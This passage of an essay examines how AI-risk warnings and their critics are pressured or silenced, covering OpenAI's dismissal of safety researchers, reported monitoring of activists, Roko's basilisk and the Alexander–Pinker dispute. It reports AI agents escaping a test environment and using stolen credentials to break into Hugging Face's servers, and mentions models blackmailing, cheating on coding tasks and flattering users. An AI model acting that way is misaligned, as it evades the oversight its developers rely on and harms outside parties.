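The evidence about the government is stronger because it doesn't depend on Johnston. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Scribner (2026) also described leading administration figures attacking the movement in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

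Trump called the danger a hoax and efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, so his stated objections were that the warnings were false and the motives behind them were bad. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. This is inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax, because a guardrail is needed only if the danger is real.

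Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made a more detailed complaint about motive. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepted that Coxon was sincere and technically able, but described him as a long-time believer in AI doom whose network knew how to manipulate the media. If Coxon held these beliefs before he joined OpenAI, his resignation is weaker evidence that what he saw there would alarm someone with an open mind. It could still be good evidence about what his colleagues say in private, which is why Marcus valued the thread even though he thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd. Marcus also objected to a claim that Coxon had been an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

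Nobody has measured how much the campaign reduced belief in the warnings. Johnston thinks it is working, because several politicians have taken up its arguments. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported less than three weeks before the November elections that Leading the Future had raised no new money in the previous quarter. By then, political groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign funding.

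### Dismissals and exit contracts at OpenAI

An employer has more control over its staff than a hostile poster has over strangers. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to bodies that oversee safety at the company, denying that they had mishandled anything (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

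OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all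 three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI's stated reason was a breach of trust, not that the researchers were wrong about AI or that their views would do harm. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule that managers enforce strictly only when the disclosure embarrasses them. To find out whether that happened here, an independent investigator would need to see the rule and the messages, and compare the case with others in which staff shared similar material for commercial reasons.

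Companies have good reasons to protect some information, such as details of how they monitor their models. But sharing it with an evaluator they have hired is much less risky than making it public, as Kaufman recognised in his vaccine example.

The dismissals could discourage future disclosures, even though they did not keep the Hugging Face incident from the public. METR had already published a detailed report on it in late August. The three researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work as they had before. Employees could be afraid even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because those who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell what is still safe to do. The claim about former colleagues is second-hand, though, and a confidential survey of OpenAI's staff would be better evidence.

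OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, refused to sign when he left in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Such a promise forbids true criticism as well as false, so it protects a company's reputation even if the company is behaving dangerously. And if nine of ten departing employees sign and say nothing, outsiders can't tell whether they were content or wanted to keep their equity. OpenAI released former employees from these promises in May 2024, after journalists revealed them.

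### Reports that Anthropic monitors activists

Companies also watch people who don't work for them. In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, Boguslaw (2026) drew on job postings and interviews with senior Anthropic security officials to report that the company was tracking protests near its property and activists near its executives. He also wrote that it was trying to predict incidents and that it sometimes reported suspects to the police before any crime. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, adds that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

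Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from *The American Prospect*, which published Boguslaw's investigation. Job postings describe what an employer wants a new hire to do, which may differ from what its security staff do now.

The obvious purpose of monitoring activists is to prevent violence, and any AI company would take precautions after the attacks on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters in April. The concern is about harm from attacks rather than from an idea. Anthropic itself publishes warnings about AI catastrophe, so it is unlikely to be monitoring activists to suppress such warnings.

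Predicting violence among peaceful campaigners is very hard, however. Suppose one activist in 10,000 intends an attack, and a monitoring system always detects that person but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent people for every attacker. If the company passed all those names to the police, people with lawful objections to its work might reasonably stay away from protests. Following up specific threats would cause much less of this harm than watching everyone who opposes rapid AI development. Stop AI, for example, reported a particular person's behaviour when it told the police about its expelled member.

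### Pressure on critics of the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study threats to humanity's survival. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field relied too heavily on one approach, which combined faith in technology with the moral view that the far future matters enormously. They did not deny that existential risks were real, but they thought the field's conclusions reflected the values of an unrepresentative group, and they wanted more varied methods and more democratic control.

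When the paper came out, Cremer described its reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some reviewers had disagreed carefully and improved the argument. Others, including senior scholars, had tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing. By her account, these scholars mainly feared that criticising prominent figures would offend the donors who funded much of the field. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

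Some readers replied that the reviewers might have thought the paper was weak, and some doubted that the donors would punish criticism. Cremer did not name the reviewers, so outsiders can't settle the matter. If she described their reasons correctly, they objected because of the paper's possible consequences, since a sound critique could cost an institute its grants as easily as a bad one. The donors need not have threatened anyone. When a few donors fund most of a field, researchers may censor themselves or one another because of what they imagine those donors want.

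Cremer and Kemp published their paper despite the pressure. Cremer's account of that pressure probably brought the paper more readers, since a story about suppression interests people who would never read an article on methodology. But readers can't tell from her account how many other researchers took similar advice and dropped a critique.

### Roko's basilisk

A better-known attempt at suppression in the same circles concerned a July 2010 post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. The threat would supposedly motivate people in the present to help. Anyone who had never heard the idea would be safe, so reading about it would put a person at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look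 at it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post, which some readers had reportedly found very distressing, and banned discussion of it on the forum for several years. He later said he had not thought the argument worked, but saw no benefit in spreading it and feared that some version might be harmful. One defence of the deletion is that a wrong idea isn't worth reading and a right one would be dangerous. But the claim that wrong ideas aren't worth reading would justify deleting every mistaken post, and people learn a good deal from seeing why an argument fails.

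Roko's argument faces strong objections. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did before, so carrying out the threat would gain it nothing unless people could somehow have verified its commitment in advance. People can also refuse to give in to such threats, which removes the reason to make them. The ban made it harder to post these replies where worried readers would have looked for them.

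The deletion backfired, as suppression usually does when people can see it and the idea can be repeated freely elsewhere. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article calling the basilisk "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and in 2018 newspapers reported that a joke about it had brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. Far more people must have learned of the idea than if the post had been left up, since few forum posts from 2010 have any readers today.

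### Sceptics and climate deniers

People who take AI risk seriously sometimes compare their critics to those who deny climate change. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew parallels between scepticism about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggested ways to reduce scepticism about AI risk among AI researchers. Answering the sceptics' arguments would be refutation, while treating their scepticism as a symptom to explain would be closer to discouraging it.

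The comparison between the AI and tobacco industries is strongest on financial motives and spending. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and one executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Fossil fuel companies later used similar methods against climate science. AI investors also have a financial interest in persuading voters that regulation is unnecessary, and they have spent heavily on politics. As with tobacco, some people inside the companies seem more worried than the industry's lobbyists.

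The comparison with climate denial fails because the evidence on AI risk is less settled. By the time the oil companies were funding doubt, scientists had measured the warming and understood its physical cause, and nearly all of them now agree that people are responsible. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. This is strong evidence that the concern isn't a fringe view. But many of the others presumably gave lower figures, and a researcher who estimates the chance at 3% isn't denying an established fact.

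The AI industry also differs from the oil industry in that the heads of several AI companies have publicly said their product might kill everyone. Marcus criticises both the warnings and the companies, so exposing industry funding would not weaken his argument. Donations to AI safety groups deserve as much scrutiny as the industry's spending.

### Alexander and Pinker

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said such debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, and that he preferred bets on checkable predictions. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

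In the letters, Pinker argued against treating intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited evidence that mental abilities tend to go together in people, other animals and AI models. He also brought up Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 they had discussed AI models that could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander had expected larger models to solve such problems, and Pinker had doubted it. The next year Pinker wrote that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially". Alexander noted that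 GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

Those forecasts are fair evidence that Pinker is bad at predicting where AI progress will stop. They don't refute his point about experiments, because even a brilliant reasoner may have to wait for a cell culture to grow. But the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't require an all-knowing AI. People also have to learn by experiment, and a machine could outwit them even if there is a lot it doesn't know.

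Much of the rest of the dispute concerned conduct. Alexander had accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people who fear AI do so because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". If Pinker did so, it was a poor way to argue, since women and conventional people can examine the same reasoning. Pinker answered that he had never criticised Alexander personally and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify remarks about a group's sex or habits. Alexander in turn called Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and admitted that he hadn't proposed the debate to seek the truth. He said he would find it satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

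In November, Pinker used that phrase as the heading for the opening of a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The reply begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The passage sounds far-fetched, as nearly any detailed story about the future does. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so it is reasonable to doubt that events will happen exactly that way, but people could lose control even if the scenario is wrong about the drones.

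Pinker also objects to AI warnings for their possible consequences. The summary of his September letter includes the warning that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He also argues that the danger is exaggerated, and readers can judge the two objections separately. Robbins (2026) points out in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both Alexander and Pinker think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

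Neither man silenced the other, and Alexander's challenge led to a fuller published statement of Pinker's views. A less famous sceptic or worrier might still read the insults and decide to keep quiet.

### Is false reassurance worse than false alarm?

Someone who believes the warnings can object even to polite and honest criticism of them. Heeding mistaken warnings would lose the world some years of technological progress, while listening to mistaken critics may lead to everyone's death. On this view, critics should keep quiet unless they are nearly certain they are right.

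Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *F* the cost of taking precautions, and *L* the loss they would prevent if the danger is real. Precautions are worthwhile if

*p* > *F* ÷ *L*

If *F* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, precautions are worthwhile whenever the danger has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. Dropping them saves 1 at best and loses about 1,000 at worst. By this argument, critics should be more than 99.9% sure that the danger isn't real before persuading people to drop the precautions.

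The predicted loss, *L*, comes from the warning itself. If it were 1,000 times larger, the critic would have to be more than 99.9999% sure. The worse the predicted disaster, the less anyone may question it, however little evidence there is, so even a false claim would be protected if it were alarming enough.

This reasoning would also protect claims that contradict each other. Suppose a second person warns that humanity will die in an engineered pandemic unless it builds superintelligent AI quickly to find a cure. By the same reasoning, nobody should criticise that warning. But the first warning calls for AI development to stop and the second for it to speed up, and people can choose between them only by asking which danger is more likely, which requires criticising both.

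Such criticism can give the public a good reason to worry less, as it did when the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008. Some people feared that this particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. No loss could be larger, so by the argument from false reassurance, physicists should not have disputed the fear. They disputed it anyway, pointing out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it. The collider has run safely since. Nobody has an equally strong argument against fears about AI, but people could find one only if they were free to look for it.

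The difference in losses is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, but not to stop people from checking how unlikely it is. A decision-maker who uses the inequality has already allowed for the size of the loss, so discouraging critics for the same reason would count it twice and leave her with a worse estimate of *p*.

A better version of the argument is that the public will believe reassurance too readily, because people prefer good news. This resembles Kitcher's worry about biased audiences. The argument needs evidence about how people respond to articles by sceptics. Even if it is correct, demanding strong proof from an official who wants to remove a safeguard does not require discouraging journalists from questioning that safeguard. In Philadelphia in 1918 and in Wuhan in 2020, false reassurance did damage because the people in charge kept contrary information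 from the public, which is a reason not to silence either side.

### What critics contribute

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and six colleagues found that critics of the catastrophe argument often appear in newspapers and on social media but have published very few systematic papers. Swoboda's team therefore reconstructed three popular objections, stating the premises of each so that others could test them. These included the objection about distraction and the objection that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe.

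One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The team deserves credit for trying to state the other side's case carefully, but critics might have built a stronger one. The scarcity of critical papers in journals also doesn't show that anyone suppressed the critics. Some may think the catastrophe argument is too speculative to be worth a paper.

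Outside the journals, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) in November 2025, a substantial critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have an obvious financial interest, but readers can judge their arguments without reference to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced humans with desires nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only genes, which contain none of what a person learns. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't rule out a poor match, since developers can reward the wrong thing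 by mistake.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that AI models have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too. They may be right that such behaviour isn't alien, but that is only partly comforting. One reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster.

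Their most important disagreement is about whether developers will get only one chance to get control methods right. Yudkowsky and Soares think these methods must work the first time an AI system becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to control but can't take over the world, which would give developers time to find and fix problems. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making no predictions about present systems that could prove them wrong, and compare their method to theology.

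Another reader answered that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be sound before anyone has tested it. Both points are true, but a claim that no present evidence could count against needs especially careful checking, because its mistakes will take longer to show up. The charge of unfalsifiability is useful if it leads Yudkowsky and Soares to say what they expect to see before a catastrophe and what would reassure them.

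The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after the essay, bears on both positions. As Barnett and colleagues expected, a serious failure occurred while the systems were still too weak to do lasting damage to humanity, and outsiders could investigate it. The agents were also seeking information they needed for a task, which looks more like cheating than like an alien plan. But they escaped from a test that was supposed to contain them, years after developers had started finding and fixing such problems. The strategy of gradual repair can work only if people like Korbak are able to tell evaluators what went wrong.
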